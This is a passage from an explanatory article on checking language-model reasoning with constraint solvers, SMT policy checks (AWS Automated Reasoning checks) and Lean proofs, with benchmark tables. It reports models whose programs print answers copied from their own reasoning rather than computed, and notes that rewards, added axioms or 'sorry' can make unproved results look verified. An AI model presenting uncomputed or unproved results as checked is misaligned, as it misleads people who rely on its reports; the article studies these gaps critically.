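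Accuracy with a solver still fell as puzzles grew. With four houses and four features, GPT-4o solved 75% of puzzles using Python, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 10% in prose. With six houses and six features, GPT-4o solved 12.5% and Claude solved none.

By 2026, recent models no longer needed a solver for puzzles of this size. In *HyperLogic*'s tests, three of them solved between 98.5% and 100% of 200 Zebra puzzles without tools. A solver still helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong 2025 model, on much larger puzzles. Ishay and Lee gave it 20 puzzles with 12 houses and 12 features. It solved none when it reasoned in prose and all of them with ASP, using about 25,000 tokens per puzzle either way.

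*HyperLogic* also includes 100 questions that its creators made too large to solve directly. Seven models answered them without tools, with a sandbox for running code, and with a sandbox that also contained a library for writing logic problems and passing them to solvers:

| Model | No tools (%) | Sandbox (%) | Sandbox and library (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.6 | 55.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7 | 40.3 | 45.7 |
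| Kimi K3 | 4.0 | 41.3 | 43.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12.0 | 39.3 | 38.3 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 5.0 | 26.0 | 33.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.0 | 20.7 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.3 | 26.0 | 20.0 |

Running code helped every model a great deal, while the library helped five and hurt two. This comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of having a solver, because the models could import solvers in the plain sandbox or ignore the library when they had it. Without the library, six of the seven models mostly wrote ordinary Python that listed the possibilities and filtered them. Even with a sandbox, accuracy was only 15.3% on questions built around minimal cores, which is a good reason to leave deletion filtering to software.

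Answering directly can work better than writing a program for everyday scheduling, because such problems may involve little search and many details. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) tested six models on calendar scheduling, trip planning, meeting planning and Zebra puzzles. Writing a program did worse than answering directly in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and task, though the paper's breakdown by type of model adds up to 16. In a sample of the failures, 95% of Qwen3's semantic errors were wrongly defined constraints, such as hours that ended at 16:00 instead of 18:00.

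Accuracy with programs also fell as the number of constraints rose. In 10 of the 12 combinations checked for this effect, accuracy on the fifth of problems with the most constraints was less than half the accuracy on the fifth with the fewest.

### Programs that repeat the model's own answer

Models that reason before writing a program often solve the problem in prose first. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three such models, which were told to leave the solving to the program. In 85% of the attempts, the model still tried out or ruled out values in its reasoning, and this took up 24% of all reasoning tokens.

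Most programs then searched for the answer again, so the extra reasoning was merely wasted. But of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 took at least part of the answer from the model's reasoning, and 47 of those printed an answer they hadn't computed. Such a program offers no more assurance than a chain of thought, and in 19 cases the printed answer was wrong. When programs searched independently, 32% were right even though the model's own answer had been wrong.

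Asking the models not to solve the problem reduced this behavior by only about a quarter. Replacing the problem's values with placeholders reduced it by 97% without lowering accuracy. For a roster, for example, the model would write a program that accepts any set of workers and limits and receives the actual values only when it runs.

### What a solver certifies

A solver can certify that an assignment meets every constraint, that no other assignment is better, or that no valid assignment exists. The last two claims need a proof that covers every alternative, which a chain of thought normally can't provide.

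*Position* (2026) argues that only deterministic methods, and systems that pass the problem to a symbolic solver, can certify that constraints hold. This is a little too strong if it means a solver must find the answer. A short program can check a roster that a model worked out in prose, as Sarkar's program did when it scored the chains of thought. A solver becomes essential when someone needs to know that a roster is the cheapest possible, or that no valid roster exists.

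All three certificates apply only to the encoding. With the invented night-shift constraint, clingo correctly proves that the program has no solution, but the manager's problem has one. If the model leaves out overtime pay, a solver can prove that a roster is the cheapest under the encoding even though another would cost less.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, measured how often such errors get through. Three models wrote programs for 100 problems, which the researchers ran on 4,577 sets of data. The models wrote plain Python, Python that called Google's CP-SAT solver, or MiniZinc, a language for constraint problems, with the same solver. These are the results for GPT-5.3-Codex:

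| Method | Correct, of all cases (%) | Correct, when the program gave an answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 63.4 | 81.2 |
| Python with CP-SAT | 70.2 | 89.3 |
| MiniZinc with CP-SAT | 52.2 | 92.4 |

About one answer in ten was still wrong when the models used a solver. Wang and colleagues audited 750 wrong answers from the three models' Python programs that used CP-SAT, and traced all of them to errors in translating the problem into code. In 38%, the model had dropped a condition from a long description, and in 36% it had misinterpreted the required output format. In the rest, it had treated the problem as a more familiar one or misread special values in the data.

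### When the solver runs out of time

Like a theorem prover, a constraint solver may run out of time before reaching a result. Google's *CP-SAT Solver* guide lists a separate status, UNKNOWN, for runs that hit a limit on time or memory. If the solver has found a valid solution but hasn't proved it optimal, the status is FEASIBLE. The exit codes of *clasp 3.3.5*, the search program inside clingo, likewise distinguish an interrupted search from a proof that no solution exists.

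A system that reports both timeouts and proofs of impossibility as "no solution" will sometimes tell a user that a problem is impossible without any proof. Sarkar's four outcomes don't include a timeout. This omission matters little for 77 small problems, but Sarkar notes that ASP can't quickly prove large problems impossible or find the best solution to large numerical ones. In deletion filtering, if a run times out after the software removes a constraint, the software should restore it. The resulting core may be larger than necessary, but its constraints will still conflict.

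Wang and colleagues gave each program 256 seconds per case. The most common failure was a missing answer, nearly always because the program timed out. On optimization problems, CP-SAT either proved its solution was optimal or ran out of time, while plain Python programs sometimes returned valid but suboptimal solutions.

Asking for faster programs didn't reliably help. The median speedup was only 3% to 12%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy with Python and CP-SAT fell from 43.9% to 36.5%. Some programs became wrong because the model had added limits it hadn't proved. For example, if the model caps a roster's cost at 1,000 but the cheapest roster costs 1,040, the solver will quickly and correctly prove that the encoding has no solution.

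## Company policies turned into logic

Some companies let a chatbot answer questions about their refund or leave policies. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that uses an SMT solver to check such answers. It became generally available in August 2025. The chatbot writes the answer itself, in prose, and the service then translates it into logic and tests it against a logical version of the policy.

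Two translations can therefore go wrong. A language model translates the policy into logic once, and people can review the result before anyone relies on it. Models also translate every question and answer as it comes in, normally without human review.

### From a document to variables and rules

In logical form, a policy consists mainly of variables and rules, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*. Each variable has a name, a type and a description in English. The type can be true or false, a whole number, a decimal, or one of a fixed set of values such as kinds of leave. Most rules are if-then statements in SMT-LIB, which puts each operator before the things it applies to:

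```text
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

This rule makes full-time employees eligible for parental leave if they have worked for more than 12 months.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues, mostly at AWS) describes how the service builds these rules. Software splits the document into passages. For each passage, a language model picks out the statements it can express in logic, writes variables and rules for them, and repairs any syntax errors. Software then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules, which is a lot for a person to review.

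The English descriptions matter because models later use them to translate questions. If `tenureMonths` is described only as "how long the employee has worked," a model may turn "2 years" into 2 instead of 24.

### Testing an answer

Suppose a full-time employee with 18 months of service asks about parental leave, and the chatbot replies that they are eligible. A model translates the facts into premises, `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 18`, and the reply into a claim, `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`. The solver checks whether the premises are compatible with the policy. It then tests whether the claim or its opposite follows from the premises and the policy, much as Z3 did with the confidentiality agreements.

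| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the policy and the premises | "You are eligible," after 18 months full-time |
| Invalid | The opposite of the claim follows | "You are not eligible," in the same case |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false | "You are eligible," with no mention of full-time work |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the policy | An employee with −3 months of service, if a rule forbids negative numbers |
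| Translation ambiguous | Too few translations agree | "Can they take leave?" |
| No translations | The policy has no variables for some or all of the text | A question about the weather |
| Too complex | The text exceeds the service's limits | A very long answer with hundreds of claims |

A "valid" verdict covers only the parts of the text that the models translated. In AWS's example, a student says they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the verdict may be "valid." The service should list the fake note as untranslated, but someone has to read that list to notice the omission.

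The verdict can also surprise people who read "if" as "only if." Suppose the chatbot tells a full-time employee with three months of service that they are eligible for leave. Under the rule above, the verdict is "satisfiable," because the rule grants leave after 12 months but doesn't deny it earlier. Most readers would call the chatbot's answer wrong, and An and colleagues' instructions for a language model acting as a judge label nearly the same case "invalid." For the solver to return that verdict, the encoding would need a second rule that denies leave to everyone else.

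A solver can find possibilities that a model misses. An and colleagues describe a park that charges $50 for admission, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can buy credits in multiples of five at $0.60 each, and each credit counts as a dollar toward up to half of the admission fee. Using credits lowers the discount to 25%. A 10% tax applies to the "final expense." A senior with $35.40 asks whether that covers low-season admission, and the chatbot says no.

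Without credits the visit costs $35.75, and two Claude models judged the chatbot's answer valid. The solver returned "satisfiable" and gave a counterexample with 15 credits. The fee is then $38.125. The credits cost $9 and cover $15 of the fee, and the visitor pays the remaining $23.125 in cash. The visitor therefore spends $32.125 before tax, or $35.34 with 10% tax.

This counterexample depends on reading "final expense" as the amount the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the $38.125 fee instead, the visit would cost $35.94 with credits, and the chatbot would be right. The solver cannot determine which reading the park intended.

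### What the 99% figure measures

The launch announcement, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), doesn't define the 99% figure in its title or describe any data behind it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the claim as "up to 99% accuracy." AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* limits the claim to "unambiguous translations."

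The closest published measurement, and probably the basis for the claim, is what An and colleagues call soundness:

```text
soundness = 1 − (wrong answers marked "valid" / all decisions)
```

They measured the service's soundness on ConditionalQA-logic, their extension of an existing set of questions about policy documents. It contains 377 correct answers and 186 that the service should not approve. They made most of the 186 by altering correct answers, for example by removing a condition or reversing the conclusion. They tested every answer three times, and the service marked wrong answers as valid in 10 of the 1,689 resulting decisions, for a soundness of 99.4%.

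It also failed to confirm correct answers in 962 of 1,131 decisions (85%). Soundness does not count these failures, so a service that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%. Accuracy in the usual sense, which counts both kinds of mistake, was 42.4%.

An and colleagues argue that soundness is the right measure for a company that wants to know how often any request will get a wrong approval. An unconfirmed answer may not be lost, because a model can revise it or an employee can take over. But a customer who sees an approved answer would want to know how often approved answers are wrong. In this test, 10 of the 179 approved answers (5.6%) were wrong.

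The table compares the service with language models that judged the answers without translating them into logic:

| Method | Wrong answers approved, of 558 | Correct answers confirmed, of 1,131 | Approvals that were wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, one translation | 27 | 317 | 7.8 |
| Solver, at least two of three translations agree | 14 | 191 | 6.8 |
| Solver, all three translations agree | 10 | 169 | 5.6 |
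| Model as judge, all three votes agree | 30 | 366 | 7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 49 | 622 | 7.3 |

The service's approvals were slightly more reliable than Sonnet's, but Sonnet confirmed more than three times as many correct answers. A better reason to use the solver may be that it lists the rules behind each verdict, so a person can check them.

The software produced the policies in this test without human review, which can improve them. An and colleagues also tested a refund policy from the airline Ryanair before and after people spent several hours correcting its rules. The number of correct answers the service confirmed rose from 11 to 20 out of 44, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. Only about a third of the test questions were kept out of the review, so the gain on new questions may be smaller.

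A chatbot can also use the verdicts to revise its answers. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of "valid" answers from 9% to 46%. The same service judged the revised answers, so some of the increase could come from wrong answers that eventually passed. Results on ConditionalQA-logic, which includes 14 questions that the documents can't answer, are some evidence against this. After up to ten rounds, the service had approved an answer to only one of these questions, while a three-vote language-model judge had approved answers to nine.

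### More than a year of service

Suppose a handbook gives 20 days of leave to employees with more than a year of service. One model might encode the condition as `(> months 12)` and another as `(>= months 12)`. This mistake is easy to make. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* describes a rule containing `(> tenureMonths 12)` as applying to employees with "12+ months," which most people would take to include exactly 12.

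An SMT solver can look for a case in which the two encodings differ:

```text
(declare-const months Int)
(declare-const leaveDays Int)
(define-fun ruleA () Bool (=> (> months 12) (= leaveDays 20)))
(define-fun ruleB () Bool (=> (>= months 12) (= leaveDays 20)))
(assert (distinct ruleA ruleB))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The solver returns "satisfiable" with `months = 12` and some number of leave days other than 20. For example, an employee with 12 months of service and no leave breaks rule B but not rule A. The two rules differ only at 12 months.

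A manager who can't read SMT-LIB can still decide whether someone with exactly 12 months of service should get the 20 days. The handbook's wording suggests they shouldn't, so `>` is probably the right operator.

But neither encoding is quite right if `months` counts completed months, as AWS recommends for such a variable. Someone who has worked for a year and ten days has `months = 12`, so under rule A they can't take the leave until they complete 13 months, even though they have already worked for more than a year. Under rule B they can take it now, but so can someone who reaches exactly one year today. The encoding has to count days to get both cases right.

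### When three translations agree

The solver found the problem with the leave rule only because the two encodings differed. If both models had written `>=`, it would have reported that the rules were equivalent. Automated Reasoning checks uses this kind of comparison for questions and answers. Several models translate the text independently, and by default the service gives a definite verdict only if all of them agree.

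Requiring three translations to agree reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10. With one translation, the service approved 4.8% of wrong answers. If the translations' errors had been independent, all three would have made such an error about 0.01% of the time, or less than once in 558 decisions. The ten remaining errors therefore probably had causes that the translations shared.

One likely cause is the policy's encoding, because the service uses only one, while it compares several translations of the answer. If that encoding mistakenly contains `>=`, three correct translations of "I have worked here for exactly 12 months" all produce the same wrong verdict. The wording of a question can also mislead several models in the same way, particularly if they learned from similar text. Their agreement on a misreading can look the same as agreement on the right meaning.

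Requiring the translations to agree also reduced the number of correct answers that the service confirmed, from 317 to 169, presumably because models often translated a correct answer in ways that weren't logically equivalent.

### Translating the encoding back into prose

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) test an encoding by translating it back. A model turns a rule into a formula, the formula into English, and that English into a second formula. Z3 then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a model identifies the step that changed the meaning, repairs it and repeats the later steps.

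They tried this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. With Claude Opus 4.6, the formulas matched for 44.7% of the traffic rules at first and for 85.3% after up to three rounds of repair. One of the researchers then read 25 of the original rules with their encodings, without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor error. Eight of the 11 that had failed were also faithful and the other three had minor errors, so most of the warnings in this small sample were false alarms.

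The test can easily miss an error in the first formula, because the later steps never use the original text. If the first encoding of the leave rule wrongly contains `(>= months 12)`, the model describes it as "at least 12 months of service" and turns that back into `(>= months 12)`, so the formulas match despite the mistake. If the second and third translations were perfect, every first encoding would pass, however wrong it was. A mismatch can still be a useful warning, since a rule that is hard to translate once is probably hard to translate again.

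Comparing the back-translation with the original text avoids this problem if the reader notices the difference between "more than" and "at least." *claimcheck* (2026) cites the example of Lean Workbook, a collection of formal mathematical problems whose creators used a model to judge whether the original and the back-translation posed the same problem. Automated Reasoning checks lets people make a similar comparison by displaying rules in plain English. It produces the English from fixed templates, so a language model can't introduce a new error in the back-translation.

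### Arranging encodings by strength

When a policy has several candidate encodings, avoiding a particular kind of error may matter more than finding an exact match. For example, a security rule that is too weak lets attackers in, which is worse than the inconvenience of a rule that is too strict. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, propose a method for choosing an encoding that errs on the safe side.

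A model writes several candidate formulas. A solver then arranges them in an entailment graph, where each arrow runs from a stronger formula to a weaker one it implies. For the leave rule, the version with `>=` is stronger because it requires the company to grant leave in one more case. The search for a rule to enforce starts from strong candidates that satisfy the original text and moves to weaker ones where possible.

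At each arrow, the solver computes the difference between the two formulas, and a language model has to judge only that difference. For the leave rule, the difference is an employee with exactly 12 months of service who doesn't get 20 days. If the company still complies with the handbook in that case, the search moves to the weaker rule; otherwise it keeps the stronger one. A search in the opposite direction looks for the strongest formula that can safely be assumed if the original statement holds.

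Acar and Goldweber tested the method on security requirements for AWS systems. Experts judged its choice safe in all 20 cases, while choosing the most common formula was unsafe in 25% of them. When the same language model evaluated each candidate as a whole, it made an unsafe choice in 25% of cases and rejected every candidate in another 30%. Judging small differences seems to have helped a great deal, although with only 20 cases, the true failure rate could still be about 15%.

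The method depends on the language model's judgments. The rule is stricter than necessary if the model wrongly rejects a step, and can be too weak if the model wrongly accepts one. In a further 152 cases, Acar and Goldweber inspected the choices that another model had flagged as suspicious and confirmed that three were unsafe. They didn't inspect the unflagged choices, so there may have been other unsafe ones.

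### Training a model to score encodings

Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model to judge whether an encoding matches its source text. Each training problem had a reference encoding, and Z3 checked whether candidate encodings were equivalent to it. They also made small changes to reference encodings, such as reversing a comparison, and kept the changes that altered the meaning but not the solver's verdict. After training, the model needs only the text and the encoding. Its score is based on the probability it gives to "Yes" rather than "No" when asked whether the encoding is correct.

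The scores here are AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good encoding scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 0.5. On 950 encodings written by models, the trained scorer reached 0.961, compared with 0.863 for agreement among five samples. The solver's verdict alone gave 0.5, because every bad encoding in the test returned the expected verdict. On a set of 488 encodings, the trained scorer reached 0.950, compared with 0.578 for translating the encodings back into prose. This fits the idea that a back-translation tends to repeat the original error.

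The scorer learned to predict equivalence to one reference encoding, which may not be the only reasonable reading of the text. If the references consistently encode "12+ months" as `> 12`, the scorer may learn to rate that mistake as correct. Some test problems also appeared in the training data under different identifiers, but the score was almost the same without them (0.955).

### Encodings that prove too much

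An encoding is vacuous if a claim follows from it for reasons unrelated to the original text. The usual cause is contradictory premises, from which any claim follows, as in the Ana question with the wrong connective. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a claim as proved by refutation only if the solver also finds that the premises can all be true together.

Ganguly and colleagues also filtered out the vacuous encodings that automatic checks could detect from the examples their models learned to imitate. They kept an attempt if it reached the right answer and at least one Z3 run returned a verdict on formulas that were neither trivial nor unconnected to the problem. Not every run had to be a complete proof. Training raised their smallest model's accuracy across 37 benchmarks from 85.6% to 97.0%, but this doesn't show how many vacuous encodings the checks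 caught, because accuracy measures only correct answers.

A policy's rules can be consistent overall and still contradict each other in a particular case. In the Ryanair policy, one rule denied a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and another granted one to anyone the airline had denied boarding. The rules conflict only for a passenger who was denied boarding on a flight that operated. For a question about that case, the service returned "impossible" and listed both rules, which showed the reviewers that the first rule was missing an exception. Testing only whether all the rules can be true together would miss this conflict, because they can be as long as no passenger is in that situation. The service also produces a quality report that flags conflicting rules. AWS gives a similar example, in which one rule grants leave to full-time employees and another denies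 it to anyone in their first year.

Other vacuous rules create no contradiction. If the model writes `eligibleForParentalLeave` as a rule with no condition, everyone is eligible, and the service will approve any answer that grants parental leave. AWS advises customers to look for such rules and add the missing conditions. An ordinary error like `>=` instead of `>` also passes every test for contradictions.

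### Who decides what "reasonable notice" means

Some rules have no exact meaning to translate. Suppose a company's handbook requires employees to give reasonable notice before taking leave. A model could define this as at least 14 days, and the solver would apply that limit consistently. But the number isn't in the handbook, so the encoding is faithful only if the company adds it. Adding it would also let employees see the limit.

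The model could instead create a true-or-false variable, `noticeIsReasonable`, without defining it. This postpones the decision about what counts as reasonable until an employee asks a question, though it seems more faithful to the policy. If the employee mentions giving five days' notice, the models that translate the question may set the variable to true or false, and may set it differently the next day. The result would show that choice only as one of its premises.

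A compromise is to define the clear cases and leave the rest open:

```text
(=> (>= noticeDays 30) noticeIsReasonable)
(=> (< noticeDays 2) (not noticeIsReasonable))
```

If the translation leaves the variable unset, the solver returns "satisfiable" between 2 and 29 days, and a manager can decide. Acar and Goldweber's two searches produce something similar for a word such as "authenticated," which could mean anything from a password to a certificate combined with a signed token. The searches yield a formula that describes exactly the cases still in dispute.

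AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* advises customers to avoid vague rules, such as "Refunds are handled on a case-by-case basis." But a company may have good reasons for that rule, such as allowing for illness or a family emergency. Replacing the rule with a number makes answers easier to check and takes away the company's discretion.

Whoever is responsible for the policy should therefore choose its meaning, since that choice can determine who gets leave or a refund. An engineer or a language model can point out the ambiguity but has no authority to resolve it. For example, Ryanair's policy offers a possible refund for delays of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who traveled anyway can claim it, so the airline would need to clarify what it meant.

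The person approving an encoding may not realize they are choosing how to interpret the policy. AWS's refinement tool proposes changes to the rules when tests fail, and the customer has to approve each one. A change from `>` to `>=` can look like a technical correction even though it gives some employees 20 more days of leave. Showing the approver the cases that change, such as an employee with exactly 12 months of service, would help. If a term such as "reasonable notice" comes from a contract or a law, a court may still read it differently from the company.

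## Mathematical answers from a code interpreter and proofs checked in Lean

Most mathematics competitions ask for a number, and a model that can run Python will often find it by trying many possibilities, though the search may reveal little about why the number is right. Lean, by contrast, checks every step of a proof, but the proof may be too long for anyone to read.

### Testing cases and proving a claim

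Suppose a problem asks for the largest number that divides n³ − n for every positive whole number n. A model might write:

```python
from math import gcd

g = 0
for n in range(1, 1001):
    g = gcd(g, n**3 - n)
print(g)
```

The program prints 6, which is correct. It proves half of the answer, that no larger number can work, because n³ − n is 6 when n = 2. But it doesn't show that 6 divides n³ − n when n is 1,001 or more.

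A pattern can hold for many cases and then fail. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The Collatz conjecture is a harder case. It is the claim that, from any positive whole number, repeatedly halving the number if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd, always leads to 1. Paulson (2026) notes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that extensive testing has found no counterexample, yet the question was still open in July 2026.

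Checking six cases is enough to prove that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every whole number n, because the remainder when n³ − n is divided by 6 depends only on the remainder when n is divided by 6. The values for n = 0 to 5 are 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, all multiples of 6. Python can do these calculations, but the model has to supply the reason that six cases are enough.

The search gives the correct answer and the six cases prove it, but factoring makes it clearer why the answer is 6. Since n³ − n equals (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), it is the product of three consecutive integers. One of them must be a multiple of 3 and at least one must be even, so the product is always divisible by 6.

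### Correct answers with steps missing

Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, studied 1,679 competition problems for which a language model had judged Python helpful but not sufficient. They call it "tool-induced myopia" when a model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. In one example, a model without tools derived a minimum step by step. With Python, the same model found the same correct answer by numerical search, without the derivation. Using Python for an exact calculation doesn't count as myopia if the solution also gives the necessary argument.

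They tested seven models on 1,000 of the problems, with and without a Python interpreter, and kept the rest for training. They used four measures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of problems with a correct final answer.
- **Miss rate** is the share of steps in a reference solution that are absent from the model's solution.
- **Win rate** is how often a judge, GPT-5, prefers one version's solution to the other's because it has fewer errors.
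- **Step accuracy** comes from another model, trained on about 800,000 labeled steps, that scores whether each step is correct.

The last three measures use only solutions with correct final answers, because they are meant to show how a model reasons rather than whether it succeeds.

| Model | Accuracy without Python (%) | Accuracy with Python (%) | Miss rate without Python (%) | Miss rate with Python (%) | Judge preferred the solution without Python (%) |
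|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 45.7 | 49.9 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 48.1 | 49.9 | 54.4 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 45.5 | 47.6 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 38.8 | 43.8 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 54.2 | 56.6 | 52.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 40.2 | 40.9 | 54.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 50.9 | 52.8 | 41.3 |
| Average | 37.8 | 43.3 | 46.2 | 48.8 | 52.4 |

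On average, Python raised accuracy by 5.5 points, but step accuracy fell from 76.7% to 71.1%. The solutions also left out more of the reference steps, and the judge preferred the versions written without Python by 52.4% to 47.6%. Algebra and arithmetic errors became less common with Python, while logic errors, unjustified assumptions and invalid strategies became more common for nearly every model.

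The judge preferred the solutions written with Python for only two models, Claude Opus 4 by a clear margin and o4-mini by a narrow one. These two also account for most of the gain in accuracy, since the other five improved by only 1.3 points on average. Both still left out more reference steps with Python, and Opus's step accuracy fell from 77.9% to 57.8%.

Most of these differences are small, and each measure has weaknesses. A valid solution that uses a different method from the reference counts as missing steps, which may explain why the miss rate is close to half even without Python. Without Python, the step scorer gave GPT-4.1-mini 93.0% and GPT-5 57.5%, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems, so the scorer is a poor guide to the quality of long solutions. GPT-5 was the judge throughout, including for its own solutions. If both of a model's answers had to be correct, the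 judge compared at most 246 pairs for GPT-4.1, and that model's 54.4% could easily be due to chance.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also read 70 solutions themselves, ten from each model, and found myopia in 54.3%. They chose solutions that the automatic measures flagged as most suspicious, so the rate among ordinary solutions is presumably lower. The gap between the two versions generally widened as the number of tool calls rose. Heavy tool use might harm reasoning, but the pattern could also arise because harder problems may need more calls.

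Changing the prompt or retraining the model can restore some of the missing argument. When Fatahi Bayat and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as hints and derive the solution mathematically, the judge preferred the new solutions over the old ones 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. They then paired each solution from the new prompt with a version that had the same results but was rewritten to rely on tool output and skip steps. Training the model to favor the first kind reduced the miss rate from 49.9% to 46.6%, and the judge preferred its solutions 58.2% of the time. Accuracy rose from the original 27.0% to 27.6%, but step accuracy fell by 2.6 points.

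### Letting code do the reasoning

*Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, from May 2026, proposes nearly the reverse. It objects that models often work out an answer in prose and then run code only to confirm it. A model may also make an arithmetic mistake in prose and copy the wrong number into its program, where Python cannot detect the mistake. Or it may describe an algorithm in prose and then write it again in code.

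The ThinC method allows a model one short plan in prose, and everything after that is code. Each block of code builds on the output of earlier blocks, and the last output gives the answer. To create training examples, the researchers had a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, solve problems in this format. They kept 12,200 solutions that were correct, ran without errors, had at least three blocks of code and spent less than half their tokens on the plan. They trained two small models to imitate these solutions, then trained them on further problems with a reward for each correct answer.

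The table shows average accuracy on five sets of competition problems:

| Model | How it works | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Prose | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Python, without further training | 62.6 |
| ASTER-4B | Alternates between prose and code | 73.8 |
| ThinC-4B | A plan, then only code | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Prose | 75.2 |

Access to Python did not help the original 4-billion-parameter model until the model was trained to use it. Imitation training alone lowered its accuracy to 48.1%, and nearly all of ThinC's improvement came from reinforcement learning. The fairest comparison for ThinC-4B is ASTER-4B, which started from the same model and had similar training. ThinC-4B scored 4.3 points higher with about half as many tool calls, although each average has a margin of error of more than four points.

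In 99.2% of cases, ThinC-4B's final answer came from the interpreter's output, so a reader can trace it to a program. That program may still test only some of the cases the problem covers. The problems used for imitation all had positive whole numbers as answers, and the later reward depended only on the final answer, so the program that stops at n = 1,000 would receive full reward for printing 6. The researchers describe intermediate values as verified because Python computed them, but this verifies only the arithmetic, not the claim that a thousand cases are enough.

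### What Lean's kernel checks

A proof in Lean has to cover every case. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean does this checking with a small program called the kernel, which Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe as a trusted checker of untrusted proofs. A language model can write the proof, and search software can fill in steps, without anyone having to trust either.

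The question about Ana's vote looks like this in Lean, simplified to one person:

```text
theorem ana_voted_no (member votedYes signed : Prop)
    (rule : member ∧ votedYes → signed)
    (isMember : member)
    (notSigned : ¬signed) : ¬votedYes :=
  fun yes => notSigned (rule ⟨isMember, yes⟩)
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement, which this time includes Ana's membership as a premise. The last line is the proof. It assumes that she voted yes. By the rule, this and her membership imply that she signed, which contradicts `notSigned`.

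The kernel checks that each part of the proof supplies what the next part needs. Here, `rule` needs evidence that Ana is a member and that she voted yes. If someone deletes `isMember`, the kernel rejects the proof.

Writing formal proofs used to take people years. By Hales's account, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres, took about 20 years of human work and is 500,000 lines long. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. People can't read proofs of that size in full, so it matters which parts they still need to read.

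### The statement, the definitions and the axioms

The first thing to read in a Lean proof is the statement being proved. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. A careless Lean version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement.

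The kernel would at least reject any proof of this false version. An error that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous, because the easier theorem may have a valid proof. For example, if the Lean statement covered only exponents divisible by 4, a seventeenth-century proof would be enough.

A short statement can also depend on long definitions. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, has about 2.5 million lines that experts have reviewed, but it doesn't yet define everything. The Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines outside Mathlib. The essential definitions for the company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups take about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the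 statement is right, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

The Lean code accompanying a paper sometimes proves a different result from the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, with Lean code for about 290 of the theorems. In around 38 of those cases, according to Xena, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved more than it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

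A reader also has to check the axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms: two statements are equal if each implies the other, a member can be chosen from any non-empty collection, and equivalent objects become equal when they are grouped together. Someone could add the theorem as a fourth axiom and then "prove" it in one line. The keyword `sorry`, which marks an unfinished step, works much the same way. A Lean command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including any `sorry`, so no one has to search the proof by hand.

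### When the kernel itself has a bug
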